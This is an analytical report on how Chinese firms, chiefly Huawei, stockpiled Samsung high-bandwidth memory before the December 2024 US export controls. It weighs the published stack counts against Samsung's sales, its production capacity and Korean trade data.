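# China's stockpile of Samsung high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 US export controls

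## What was bought, and why there was time to buy it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip and supplies it with data much faster than ordinary memory can. During 2024, Chinese companies bought millions of units, mostly from Samsung Electronics of South Korea, before a US export control ended the trade at the end of the year. The most important buyer was Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that also designs the Ascend series of AI chips. Chinese factories could not yet make comparable memory, so the foreign stock limited how many Ascends Huawei could build. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the total at about 13 million units, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Most later estimates are based on that count.

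### The memory and the chips that need it

Ordinary computer memory, or DRAM, comes as separate chips that connect to the processor across a circuit board, through fairly narrow channels. To make HBM, a manufacturer stacks several DRAM dies (the small rectangles of silicon that hold the circuits) and wires them together with thousands of tiny vertical connections called through-silicon vias. Another die at the bottom handles the traffic between memory and processor. Analysts count the Chinese purchases in finished stacks.

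Most of those purchases were of HBM2E, an older generation than HBM3 and HBM3E. Samsung (2020) built its HBM2E stack from eight 16-gigabit dies, for a total of 128 gigabits, or 16 gigabytes (GB). I-Connect007's *Samsung to Advance High Performance Computing Systems with Launch of Industry's First*, a reprint of the launch notice, puts the speed at 410 GB per second per stack.

The stacks then go to a packaging plant, which mounts them next to the processor on a shared slab of silicon called the interposer. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) explains that this closeness allows many more parallel channels than a circuit board does. Because the memory and processor come from different factories and are joined only at this stage, a government can block one without blocking the other.

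An AI processor is unfinished without its HBM, because the design has fixed places and connections for the stacks and no ordinary memory module fits there. Huawei could in principle design a chip around slower kinds of memory, but Patel and colleagues judge those unsuitable for leading language models. The processor does its calculations faster than ordinary memory can deliver the numbers, and then it sits idle. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes this idle time as an expense that no operator of a large data centre can afford, because each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

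The Ascend 910B usually carries 64 GB of memory in four 16 GB stacks. The 910C combines two of the same processor dies in one package and carries 128 GB in eight stacks. A million stacks is therefore enough for at most 250,000 of the 910B or 125,000 of the 910C, before packaging losses.

### Why Samsung was the seller

Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In 2024 only Samsung had both the spare product and the motive to sell to China in bulk. Micron had held back from selling HBM there since 2023, according to the Reuters report *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024). SK Hynix was concentrating on the newest generations for customers such as Nvidia, and had already sold all of its 2024 output and nearly all of 2025's.

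Samsung was in a weaker position. *Chinese firms have been stockpiling Samsung's HBM chips for months* (Shaik, 2024) notes that its HBM had gone months without Nvidia's certification. The approval that reportedly came that summer was for HBM3 for the Chinese market. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung sold to Chinese customers because it had failed to get into the supply chain for Western AI chips. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital Partners, told Reuters that American AI companies had booked the other suppliers' capacity. Chinese buyers also mostly wanted HBM2E, while the worldwide shortage was in the advanced generations.

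South Korea's trade ministry later said that Samsung exported some lower-specification HBM to China and that this was a small portion of the total, according to Chiang and Chen's *South Korea downplays the impact of US' HBM export control*. That is hard to reconcile with the account of one Reuters source, who attributed roughly 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024 to China.

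### What Huawei could legally buy

Huawei was in a much worse legal position than other Chinese buyers. US controls in October 2022 and October 2023 restricted AI processors and chipmaking equipment, but CSIS points out that they put no country-wide limit on HBM. With minor exceptions, a Chinese company that was not on a US trade blacklist could order HBM from Samsung like any other customer.

Huawei was on the Entity List, which names companies that need a US licence to receive controlled goods. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, extended that requirement to foreign-made chips produced with US technology or equipment, whenever the seller knows that Huawei is a party to the deal. Its best-known effect was to force the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to stop manufacturing Huawei's designs. Samsung also makes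 its memory on US equipment, so the requirement applied to direct sales of HBM to Huawei. BIS does not publish individual licences, so outsiders cannot tell whether Samsung ever held one for such a sale.

Yet Yang and colleagues named Huawei among the buyers, and one of their sources said Huawei was using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues allege that Samsung sold to other Chinese customers, which then passed the stock on to Huawei. If so, Samsung's sales may have been legal, depending on what it knew, or had reason to know, about where the memory would end up.

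Samsung and SK Hynix declined to comment to Reuters in August 2024, and Huawei, Baidu and Tencent did not respond. Both Korean companies have since told the news site The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020 (Stan 2026, *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*). They made these statements for a story about smuggling, not in answer to questions about the 2024 sales. SK Hynix's denial is compatible with the claim in AI Frontiers that Huawei's stock includes a smaller amount of SK Hynix memory, because Huawei could have obtained that memory through intermediaries.

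### A long run-up

The industry had months of warning about the control. According to CSIS, American commentators were already suggesting HBM as a logical next target in early 2024. In February, CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's largest DRAM maker) reportedly began buying equipment to make its own HBM. At the start of April, Fortune (2024) reported that Washington was pressing South Korea to tighten its controls on chip exports to China. Asia Business Daily's *China AI Chip Development Completely Blocked*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, was preparing in June to ask the Netherlands and Japan to block exports of equipment for making HBM. By the end of July, the press was reporting that draft controls covered HBM2 and everything newer, so buyers of HBM2E had good reason to think it would be included.

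On August 6 Yang and colleagues reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Chinese companies had been buying more Samsung HBM since early in the year. Besides Huawei and Baidu, the buyers included Tencent, satellite manufacturers and Haawking, a chip-design start-up that had recently placed an order. The report is good evidence that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM, mainly HBM2E. It doesn't establish how much they stockpiled, since Yang and colleagues described the volume and value as hard to estimate.

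Reuters's sources also expected the US to publish its rules in August. Publication slipped to December, which gave companies that had been buying against the August deadline almost four more months. Officials kept discussing the matter in public during that time. In September, Estevez urged Korean chipmakers to supply their HBM to allies rather than to adversaries such as China, according to Daum's *US ups pressure on Korea to join China chip curbs* (2024). On November 27, Bloomberg's *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024) reported that the rules could arrive the following week with provisions on HBM. The rules were published that week and included HBM provisions.

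### What the December 2024 rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the control on December 2, 2024, and published it in the Federal Register three days later as *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule defines the controlled memory by its "memory bandwidth density", a stack's bandwidth in GB per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Any HBM with a density above 2 needs a licence to go to China, and BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded that. It used density rather than bandwidth alone so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using a larger number of smaller stacks.

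A foreign direct product rule extends the control to memory made in South Korea. Under this rule, the US claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with US technology, software or tools. If the buyer is headquartered in China, BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial.

HBM2E falls well within this definition. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* assumed an area of 100 to 125 square millimetres and a top speed of 461 GB per second, which gives a density of 3.7 to 4.6. With the same areas, Samsung's 410 GB per second stack has a density of about 3.3 to 4.1. Patel and colleagues wrongly describe the control as applying to "anything more advanced than HBM2E". The error matters because Chinese companies would have had little reason to rush to buy HBM2E if it had stayed legal to sell.

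Some of the confusion may come from a second number in the rule, 3.3. CSIS gives it as the threshold of the country-wide control, but it is only the ceiling of a licence exception. HBM below 3.3 can still go to China without a licence if the exporter has its headquarters in the US or an allied country and meets strict conditions:

- The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, with no distributor in between.
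- The exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site.
- If the packaging firm is not from the US or an allied country, the finished chips must come back to the exporter, who checks that the number of stacks matches the number sent out.
- The finished chip must stay under the performance limits that BIS sets for AI processors.

South Korea's trade ministry thought the exception might cover HBM2 but nothing newer, according to Asia Business Daily's *Minimizing Impact on Korean Companies from US HBM Export Controls*. The Next Platform's estimate of 3.1 for HBM2 fits that reading. Samsung's 410 GB per second HBM2E might also qualify, since its density is 3.28 at the largest assumed area. This makes no practical difference for the stockpile because, as CSIS observes, the conditions exclude AI chips such as the Ascend in any case.

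The rule took effect on the day of the announcement, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until December 31. A savings clause also let a shipment proceed without a licence if it was aboard a carrier under an actual order on January 6, 2025, and the exporter completed delivery by February 3. Samsung thus had four weeks to keep selling HBM2E to most Chinese customers under the old rules, and the last consignments had about another month to arrive. The grace period did not change Huawei's status, because the 2020 licence requirement stayed in force.

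### The dispute over advance notice

Critics of the control blame the stockpile on the advance warning. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, complained in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that the government had "telegraphed the bans on HBM for nine months" when it could have imposed them immediately. CSIS sees the stockpiling as part of a pattern, since Huawei had also stockpiled several years' supply of critical US chips before the restrictions of 2020 tightened. It says Chinese companies respond to a coming control far faster than Washington and its allies can write one. AI Frontiers concludes that future controls should come with as little notice as possible, and accepts that this would lose some support among allies.

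The defence of the delay is that it secured other governments' cooperation. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, told a defence forum that December that she was working with those governments because "I have to make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe. Those governments were hard to persuade. Japan and the Netherlands regarded the American threat to control their companies' sales directly as a gross overreach, Hawkins reported. South Korea's trade minister, Cheong Inkyo, wanted "some kind of carrots" for countries and companies that complied, according to The Japan Times (2024).

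This is a good defence of the delay on equipment, which the same package also covered. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers can fill orders that American firms have to refuse, so it was worth waiting a while for their governments' consent. It is a weaker defence of the delay on memory. Two of the three large HBM makers were Korean, but both depended on US tools, and the third was American, so Washington could stop all three on its own authority. South Korea's trade ministry described the December measure similarly, as an independent US decision made after close consultation. US law also allowed BIS to issue the rule without prior notice. A sudden ban would still have hurt relations with Seoul, and Patel and colleagues themselves call Korean cooperation critical to enforcement.

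Secrecy could not have prevented all of the stockpiling, either. Reuters's sources said the extra buying began at the start of 2024, months before the press reported that HBM was a target, and Huawei needed memory, regardless of US policy, for the chips it was already building. An unannounced ban in August would have stopped the autumn and December purchases, but China would have kept the memory it had already bought.

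The four weeks in December are the hardest part of the notice period to defend on diplomatic grounds, because the text was final and the consultations were over. BIS said companies needed the time before the compliance dates to classify their products and prepare. If SemiAnalysis is right that Samsung shipped 7 million of its 11.4 million stacks in that month, more than half of them shipped during the part of the notice period that had least to do with allies.

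## Where the figures of 11.4 and 13 million come from

The stack counts in circulation all appear to come from two SemiAnalysis reports, from April and September 2025. CSIS published an estimate slightly earlier, but it measured the stockpile in time rather than stacks, so CSIS is not the source of the 13 million figure.

### The CSIS estimate

The estimate is in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which Gregory Allen, director of the think tank's AI centre, published on March 7, 2025. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had enough HBM to meet its internal expectations for "at least a full year's worth of production". Most of the memory came from Samsung, possibly through shell companies, before the December controls took effect. The heading above the passage gives a slightly higher amount, "more than a year's worth".

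Converting that into a number of stacks requires knowing how many chips Huawei expected to make, which CSIS does not report. A year's memory would be 4 million stacks if Huawei was planning to make 500,000 910Cs, and 8 million if it was planning to make a million. CSIS thinks Huawei probably had enough memory for a million 910Cs, but it infers this from the long notice, which gave Huawei time to buy. Later in the same report, CSIS says it is "unclear how much HBM Huawei has on hand".

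CSIS's other work on the subject doesn't give the missing number. Its December 2024 analysis of the rule calls the stockpiling massive but gives no quantity. Allen's later testimony to a House subcommittee, *DeepSeek*, drew on the March report but left out the HBM stockpile. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* uses SemiAnalysis data to count about 4.6 million finished AI processors in China by the end of 2025, but that count doesn't cover memory.

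### The two SemiAnalysis counts

The figure of 13 million first appeared on April 16, 2025, in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks "before any HBM bans", enough for 1.6 million 910C chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* is mainly about a Huawei system that links 384 of these chips, and it covers the memory supply in a few paragraphs. It calls Samsung the number one supplier of HBM to China without estimating its share, and it gives no source for the total.

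In September, Patel and colleagues kept the total of 13 million stacks and wrote that Samsung had "directly provided" 11.4 million of them, including 7 million between the announcement of the rule and the compliance date. They attributed the remaining 1.6 million to other providers and "methods of shipment". SemiAnalysis doesn't break down this remainder, which could include both SK Hynix memory and Samsung memory that arrived indirectly. Samsung may therefore have made more than 11.4 million of the stacks that reached China.

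The total did not change between April and September, which is a little odd because SemiAnalysis alleged in April that more HBM2E was still reaching China on top of the 13 million. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, was supposedly sending stacks to Faraday, a chip-design company. Faraday had a packaging firm attach them to a cheap processor die, because the ban applied to loose stacks but not to finished chips below a performance limit. SemiAnalysis suspected that the solder was deliberately weak so that Chinese buyers could easily remove the memory.

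By September the firm believed that this route had closed. If the "methods of shipment" include this route, SemiAnalysis should have raised the total or lowered its figure for purchases before the ban, but Patel and colleagues mention no revision. The amounts may have been too small to change a rounded figure, or SemiAnalysis may have reused the April total.

### What the counts leave unclear

Neither report gives a start date for its count. January 2024 is a natural starting point, since the extra buying that Yang and colleagues reported began around then. But a count starting in 2022 or 2023 would include ordinary purchases of memory for chips that had left the factory long before the ban.

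The 13 million figure is best read as cumulative deliveries, although "stockpile" suggests stock on hand. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that China "has procured" 13 million stacks and would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. Huawei must already have put a large part of the memory into finished chips by September.

China had probably used some of the memory before the ban. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and these contained at least 2 million stacks. If the 13 million stacks include these, China had at most about 11 million left at the end of 2024. The figure of 1.6 million chips doesn't allow for this, since it is 13 million divided by eight.

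The timing of the 7 million is also uncertain. Patel and colleagues first place these shipments in "the 1-month gap" between announcement and enforcement, but in the next paragraph they write that Samsung exported as much as possible "in that one quarter". Samsung would have had to ship about 240,000 stacks a day to export 7 million in the 29-day gap, or about 76,000 a day from October to December.

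The choice also affects how sudden the rush looks. If the count starts in January 2024, then on the one-month version Samsung shipped 4.4 million stacks over eleven months, or 400,000 a month, and then more than seventeen times that in December. On the quarterly version, it shipped about 490,000 a month through September and then a little under five times as many each month through December. Samsung could perhaps have managed the bigger jump by selling off a large inventory, but the one-month version is a much stronger claim.

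SemiAnalysis probably meant the one-month version, because it is more explicit and "quarter" could be a slip. The September report is also wrong about whether the rule covers HBM2E. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), a later SemiAnalysis report, gets this right.

Huawei's share is harder to work out. In April, SemiAnalysis attributed all 13 million stacks to Huawei. In September it attributed them to China as a whole, but it also wrote that Samsung's Chinese customers had sent their stock to Huawei, and it still converted the entire total into a number of Huawei's Ascend chips. Some of those customers had their own uses for the memory, such as Baidu, which also designs AI chips.

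Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing, assumes in a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia that 80 percent of the stacks, or about 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It uses the same percentage for smuggled HBM, where it explains that 80 percent is roughly Huawei's share of the AI computing power that China produces. This is a reasonable guess, but a share of production isn't evidence of who bought the memory, and a company that stockpiled more aggressively than its rivals would have ended up with more than its share of production.

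### How the numbers changed in retelling

Later figures match SemiAnalysis's too closely to be separate estimates, but the details around them have changed. As a small example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) says Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks "in December 2024 alone". It had been unclear whether the period was a month or a quarter, and Epoch AI specifies a month without offering new evidence. The table compares the main versions.

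| Work | Stacks | Supplier | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 million | Samsung the largest | Huawei |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 13 million, including 7 million in the gap before enforcement | Samsung 11.4 million, others 1.6 million | China, with stock passed on to Huawei |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | 6 million, plus 7 million in the final month | Samsung for all 13 million | Huawei and Baidu for the 6 million, Huawei and other Chinese companies for the 7 million |
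| Epoch AI, Huawei and Nvidia comparison, 2026 | "More than 10 million" in the main text, 13 million in the notes | Foreign suppliers | Chinese firms in the main text, Huawei alone in one note, 80 percent Huawei in another |

AI Frontiers made the largest change. It appears to get its 6 million by subtracting 7 million from 13 million, but the 13 million includes other suppliers. Subtracting 7 million from Samsung's 11.4 million leaves 4.4 million, so AI Frontiers overstates Samsung's earlier sales by more than a third relative to SemiAnalysis. It also contradicts its own remark that some of Huawei's stockpiled memory came from SK Hynix.

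The names Huawei and Baidu in the AI Frontiers sentence probably come from an August 2024 story by Yang and colleagues, which opened with "Huawei and Baidu as well as start-ups". AI Frontiers seems to have combined the two names with a remainder from SemiAnalysis's figures, which makes it look as if two companies bought what SemiAnalysis attributes to the whole country.

The model behind Epoch AI's text starts from 13 million, so the text's "more than 10 million" is not a second, more cautious estimate. The notes are also inconsistent. In one, Huawei acquires all 13 million "in the last few months of 2024", and in the next it gets only 80 percent of them. The timing in the first note also fits poorly with the Reuters evidence that the buying was under way early in the year.

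The CSIS estimate also changed when it was repeated. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025), which drew partly on a news agency's summary, reported that the memory was sufficient for a year according to "Huawei's internal assessment". In the CSIS original, Huawei's production forecast was internal, but the judgement that the memory would cover it came from CSIS's unnamed sources. TrendForce's wording could mislead readers into thinking that someone had seen a company document.

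### How much weight one count can bear

We thus have one independent count of the stacks, from SemiAnalysis, and one estimate of how long they would last, from CSIS. The two are probably separate, because CSIS published almost six weeks before SemiAnalysis's first number and credits SemiAnalysis elsewhere in the same report for figures on DeepSeek's processors. But CSIS's unnamed "industry sources" could overlap with SemiAnalysis's contacts, since analysts of this trade talk to many of the same people.

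Even if the two used entirely different sources, CSIS would support only part of the SemiAnalysis account. Both say Huawei acquired a large amount of HBM before the ban, mostly from Samsung, but CSIS does not confirm the size of the stockpile. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, which would take about 6 million stacks before packaging losses. A stockpile half as large as SemiAnalysis's total could therefore also have lasted "at least a full year".

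The main reason to take the count seriously is SemiAnalysis's access to the industry. The firm sells detailed models of the memory and AI chip markets, so it has a commercial interest in estimating shipments accurately. Wang and colleagues draw on company filings and conversations with people in the industry. A similar case also provides a rough check on the firm's work. Huawei secretly obtained processor dies from TSMC through intermediaries, and SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million. Government officials told CSIS that it was more than 2 million. The two figures are compatible, though SemiAnalysis's may be too high.

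However, SemiAnalysis has not publicly explained how it arrived at the count. It credits its chart of HBM shipments only to itself. It credits the CoAsia chart to company reports as well, so readers can look up CoAsia's revenue, but they have no source to check for Samsung's 11.4 million stacks. SemiAnalysis also gives no margin of error. A model built on rough assumptions can produce a figure that looks as precise as 11.4 million, so the precision does not show that there is a detailed data series behind it.

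Industry contacts can also be badly wrong. In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing two anonymous people, reported that about 40 percent of the AI chips from SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, were usable. CSIS's sources said the real figure was 20 percent. An unexplained shipment count could be off by a similar factor.

SemiAnalysis also campaigns for tighter controls. Patel and colleagues write that "by no means should HBM be allowed to be shipped into China", urge the government to put CXMT on the Entity List, and take credit for exposing the CoAsia route. This doesn't bias the total in an obvious direction. A huge stockpile makes Washington's slowness look worse, but it weakens the report's central argument that the controls were working and Huawei was about to run out of memory. The 7 million deserves more suspicion, because a large last-minute rush supports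 the complaint about advance notice and, if the total is held fixed, doesn't weaken the central argument.

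## Testing the count against Samsung's output and sales

Samsung doesn't publish its HBM revenue or the number of stacks it sells, but outsiders can check whether SemiAnalysis's count is consistent with Samsung's 2024 output and revenue. The evidence from company statements, market researchers and Korean export data is rough, and most of the calculations below need at least one assumed input.

### Samsung's HBM revenue

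The simplest estimate of Samsung's HBM revenue in the fourth quarter subtracts the other two makers' revenue from the world total. Epoch AI puts the world HBM market at $7.5 billion that quarter, using company disclosures and market shares from Counterpoint Research. SK Hynix had DRAM revenue of $10.46 billion, according to TrendForce figures in TechPowerUp (2025), and said HBM was 40 percent of it, or about $4.2 billion. That leaves $3.3 billion for Samsung and Micron. Micron's HBM revenue passed $1 billion in the fiscal quarter that ended in February 2025. Assuming Micron's HBM revenue was between $0.5 billion and $1 billion in the fourth quarter, Samsung's was $2.3 billion to $2.8 billion.

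*Samsung earnings sink amid slow transition to AI chips* (The Korea Times, 2025) reports that Samsung told investors its fourth-quarter HBM revenue was 1.9 times its third-quarter revenue, which puts the third quarter at about $1.2 to $1.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the world HBM market was $6 billion in the first half of the year. If Samsung's share was 35 to 45 percent, which is also an assumption, it earned $2.1 to $2.7 billion in that half and between $5.6 and $7 billion over the full year.

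### What the stacks were worth

Contract prices for HBM2E are private. Epoch AI assumes $15 per GB for smuggled HBM, or $240 for a 16 GB stack. For the December purchases, it assumes $12 to $15 per GB and published a value of $1.4 billion for 7 million stacks, which is $200 per stack. These dollar values don't confirm the count, because Epoch AI calculates them by multiplying SemiAnalysis's number by an assumed price.

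Samsung's output points to a lower price. *SK Hynix, Samsung see exports of multi-chip packages fall in January 2025* (Chiang and Strom, 2025) gives an industry estimate of Samsung's HBM supply of just over 2 billion GB in the fourth quarter and perhaps 1 billion in the next. The unit must be gigabits, because 2 billion gigabytes would have cost $24 billion even at $12 per GB, more than three times the world market. Two billion gigabits is 250 million GB, so if Samsung sold what it supplied, its average price across all HBM generations was about $9 to $11 per GB. HBM2E was an old product and probably cost no more than the average, although buyers rushing to beat the export controls may have paid extra.

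| Stacks | At $160 each ($10 per GB) | At $200 each | At $240 each ($15 per GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | $1.1 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 11.4 million | $1.8 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 13 million | $2.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.1 billion |

The comparisons below use $200.

### China's share of Samsung's sales

The early purchases fit easily within Samsung's estimated sales to China. If China supplied 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, as a Reuters source said, it spent $0.63 to $0.81 billion, enough for 3.2 to 4.1 million stacks. SemiAnalysis's figures imply 2.4 to 2.9 million for the same period. Some of the money may have gone to more expensive HBM3, which would narrow the gap.

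Sales of 11.4 million stacks would have made up 33 to 41 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue for the whole year, which is a little above the Reuters figure but not absurd. Other press reports, including Air Freight News' *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in Q1* at the end of January 2025, give a share of about 20 percent. That figure probably leaves out the rush to stockpile, because The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China* gave the same one when the rule came out in early December.

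South Korea's trade ministry called these exports small, but The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry was comparing them with "sales", not with HBM alone. Samsung's memory revenue in 2024 was 84.46 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025), and $2.3 billion is about 4 percent of that. The ministry and the Reuters source could therefore both be right.

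The count is harder to reconcile with Samsung's fourth-quarter sales. Sales of seven million stacks would have made up 50 to 61 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue that quarter. SemiAnalysis's figures also imply that sales to China accounted for roughly all of the $1.1 to $1.3 billion increase in that revenue from the third quarter.

Samsung's account of the quarter offers little positive evidence of a rush on the scale SemiAnalysis describes. On its earnings call, the company said it had supplied more HBM3E to several GPU makers and data-centre customers, and that HBM3E had overtaken HBM3 (Hwang, 2025, *삼성전자 4분기 반도체 영업익 2.9조…1분기 실적 개선 제한적*, in Korean). It also said HBM revenue was slightly below its expectations, partly because of geopolitical issues. A rush of Chinese orders after December 2 should have pushed revenue above an earlier forecast. Weak HBM3E sales could have hidden such a rush,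 however, since Samsung also said demand was shifting towards an improved version due in the new year.

Samsung (2025) reported that its HBM sales fell in the first quarter of 2025 because of export controls and because customers were waiting for the improved HBM3E. Estimated supply fell by about 1 billion gigabits, which equals 7.8 million stacks of 16 GB. If the whole drop was lost Chinese business, the count of 7 million stacks in the fourth quarter is about right. But Samsung attributed part of the drop to customers waiting for the new product, so 7.8 million is better read as an upper limit on the lost Chinese business.

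### Whether Samsung could have made them

Seven million eight-die stacks need 56 million good DRAM dies, and 11.4 million stacks need about 91 million dies. Converting these figures into wafers, the 300 mm discs on which Samsung makes the dies, requires the size of a die and the share of dies that end up in working stacks.

Epoch AI uses a standard footprint of 11 by 11 mm for an HBM stack, and the dies inside can't be larger than that. About 500 dies of that size fit on a wafer. TrendForce's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (2024) puts the yield of HBM, including stacking, 20 to 30 percent below that of DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs. Assuming DDR5 yields about 90 percent, HBM yields around 65 percent, or 325 usable dies per wafer. Samsung would then need about 172,000 wafers for 7 million stacks and 281,000 for 11.4 million. These wafer counts exclude the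 base die at the bottom of each stack.

TrendForce expected Samsung's HBM capacity to reach around 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024. At that rate, Samsung would need a little over two months to make 11.4 million stacks. It had less capacity earlier in the year, but even if it averaged half as much, they would have used 36 percent of the year's wafers. Capacity therefore doesn't rule out the annual figure.

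Samsung could not have made 7 million stacks in December. The order would have taken 172,000 wafers, a third more than Samsung's factories could process in a month, and Samsung was also making HBM3 and HBM3E on the same capacity. The claim fails even with more generous assumptions. With 600 dies per wafer and a yield of 80 percent, the order would still have taken 117,000 wafers, or 90 percent of a month's capacity.

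HBM also takes more than two quarters to make, from starting a wafer to final packaging, according to TrendForce, so Samsung must have started anything it shipped in December by about the middle of the year. The December 2 announcement could have changed who got the stacks and how quickly they shipped, but it couldn't have added to the supply.

If the one-month version is right, most of the memory must have come from inventory. Even if half of Samsung's capacity was producing HBM2E, which is a generous assumption, December's output would have been about 2.6 million stacks, and Samsung would have needed another 4.4 million in inventory.

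An inventory of that size is possible but a little strange, because Chinese companies had been asking for this memory all year and Samsung had little reason to keep millions of stacks until the last four weeks. In January 2024, Samsung expected advanced HBM to make up 90 percent of its sales volume in the second half of the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Concall] Samsung Electronics "HBM Sales Volume Sets Record... 4Q Up 3.5x YoY"* (2024). If Samsung had kept to that plan, all its older HBM in the fourth quarter would have come to about 1.6 million stacks, but its trouble with Nvidia may have led it to make more HBM2E than planned. TrendForce said in TechPowerUp that Samsung began concentrated HBM shipments only towards the end of 2024. Samsung may have been clearing its warehouse, although late HBM3E deliveries would explain the timing equally well.

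Seven million stacks look much more feasible if spread over the whole quarter. They would have taken about 44 percent of Samsung's capacity for the three months and made up about 45 percent of the 2 billion gigabits that industry observers think it supplied.

### The memory that US chip designers did not use

Epoch AI estimates how much HBM went into chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and subtracts that from world supply. The remainder was 36 percent of the market, or about $2.65 billion, in the fourth quarter of 2024. It fell to 15 percent, or $940 million, in the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI interprets these figures as evidence of the stockpiling and its abrupt end.

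The fall is large, equal to 8.6 million stacks at $200 each. The remainder's earlier rise in dollars came mainly from growth in the whole market. By Epoch AI's figures, the four American designers took 64 to 68 percent of world HBM throughout 2024, so a remainder of 36 percent was normal for that year. From the third quarter to the fourth, the remainder grew by about $0.9 to $1.1 billion, enough for 4.4 to 5.4 million additional stacks.

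These numbers are consistent with purchases of several million stacks in the quarter, and 7 million is easily possible. They can't establish the amount, because the remainder also includes every other chip designer's purchases, unused stock and any errors in the model. Epoch AI recommends treating the remainder as a directional signal and trusting annual figures more than quarterly ones. The annual remainder, roughly $6 billion, is large enough for any of the three counts.

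### What Korean trade data can and cannot separate

Korean customs figures would be the best independent check if they listed HBM separately, but the closest category, multi-chip packages, also contains mobile memory. KED Global's *SK Hynix's HBM exports plummet, now susceptible to seasonal demand* (2025) reports that exports in this category from Samsung's main plants fell 62.3 percent between December and January. SK Hynix's fell 29.8 percent, or 19.3 percent when adjusted for the number of working days. The same adjustment would make Samsung's fall about 57 percent.

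Samsung's exports dropped much more sharply than its rival's, which had little Chinese HBM business to lose. This pattern fits a year-end rush. But Korea's exports of these packages to Taiwan also halved, from $2.03 billion to $994 million, and most HBM sent there is for Nvidia and other TSMC customers. Part of Samsung's drop was therefore probably unrelated to the Chinese stockpile.

Broader statistics are a worse test of the count, because HBM is too small a part of them. Samsung's sales in China rose by 22.7 trillion won (about $16 billion) in 2024. Sales of 11.4 million HBM stacks would account for only about 14 percent of that increase, even if Samsung had sold none in China the year before. The Korea Times says analysts widely credited HBM stockpiling for the increase, but most of it more likely came from Samsung's average memory price, which rose about 63 percent that year.

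Mobile World Live's *Korea chip sales to China plunge* (2025) similarly attributes a fall in Korean chip exports to the HBM control. January's exports to China were $5.6 billion, down 22.5 percent, or about $1.6 billion, from a year earlier. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that Samsung was selling China $80 to $100 million of HBM a month in early 2024. Losing all of those sales would explain about 6 percent of the fall.

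Customs records also don't reliably show where the chips end up. Hong Kong took 18.4 percent of Korea's chip exports in 2024, and Asia News Network's *South Korea's chip exports to China slow amid surge in Taiwan shipments* notes that much of this trade probably continues to the mainland. A count of direct exports to China would miss it. Including all exports to Taiwan would overcount, because they combine memory for Nvidia with any that intermediaries sent on to China.

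### The teardown of the Ascend 910C

Physical evidence confirms that at least some of Huawei's memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to identify their components, examined multiple samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* reported in October 2025 that the firm found TSMC processor dies and an older generation of HBM. GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC'* identifies the memory as HBM2E from both Samsung and SK Hynix.

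This is the strongest evidence that Samsung's HBM2E reached Huawei, since it doesn't depend on anonymous sources or market models. It also confirms that the stockpile wasn't all made by Samsung. But a few opened chips can't show how many stacks Huawei had or when the memory arrived, so they don't distinguish a purchase in 2024 from one that evaded the controls afterwards.

### The range that remains

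Samsung's output and sales are consistent with China buying roughly 6 to 14 million of its HBM stacks in 2024. The low end assumes that China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue stayed at 20 percent all year. That is probably too low, because Samsung blamed export controls for part of the later fall in sales. The high end assumes a 30 percent share through September, then adds the full 7.8-million-stack drop in Samsung's supply.

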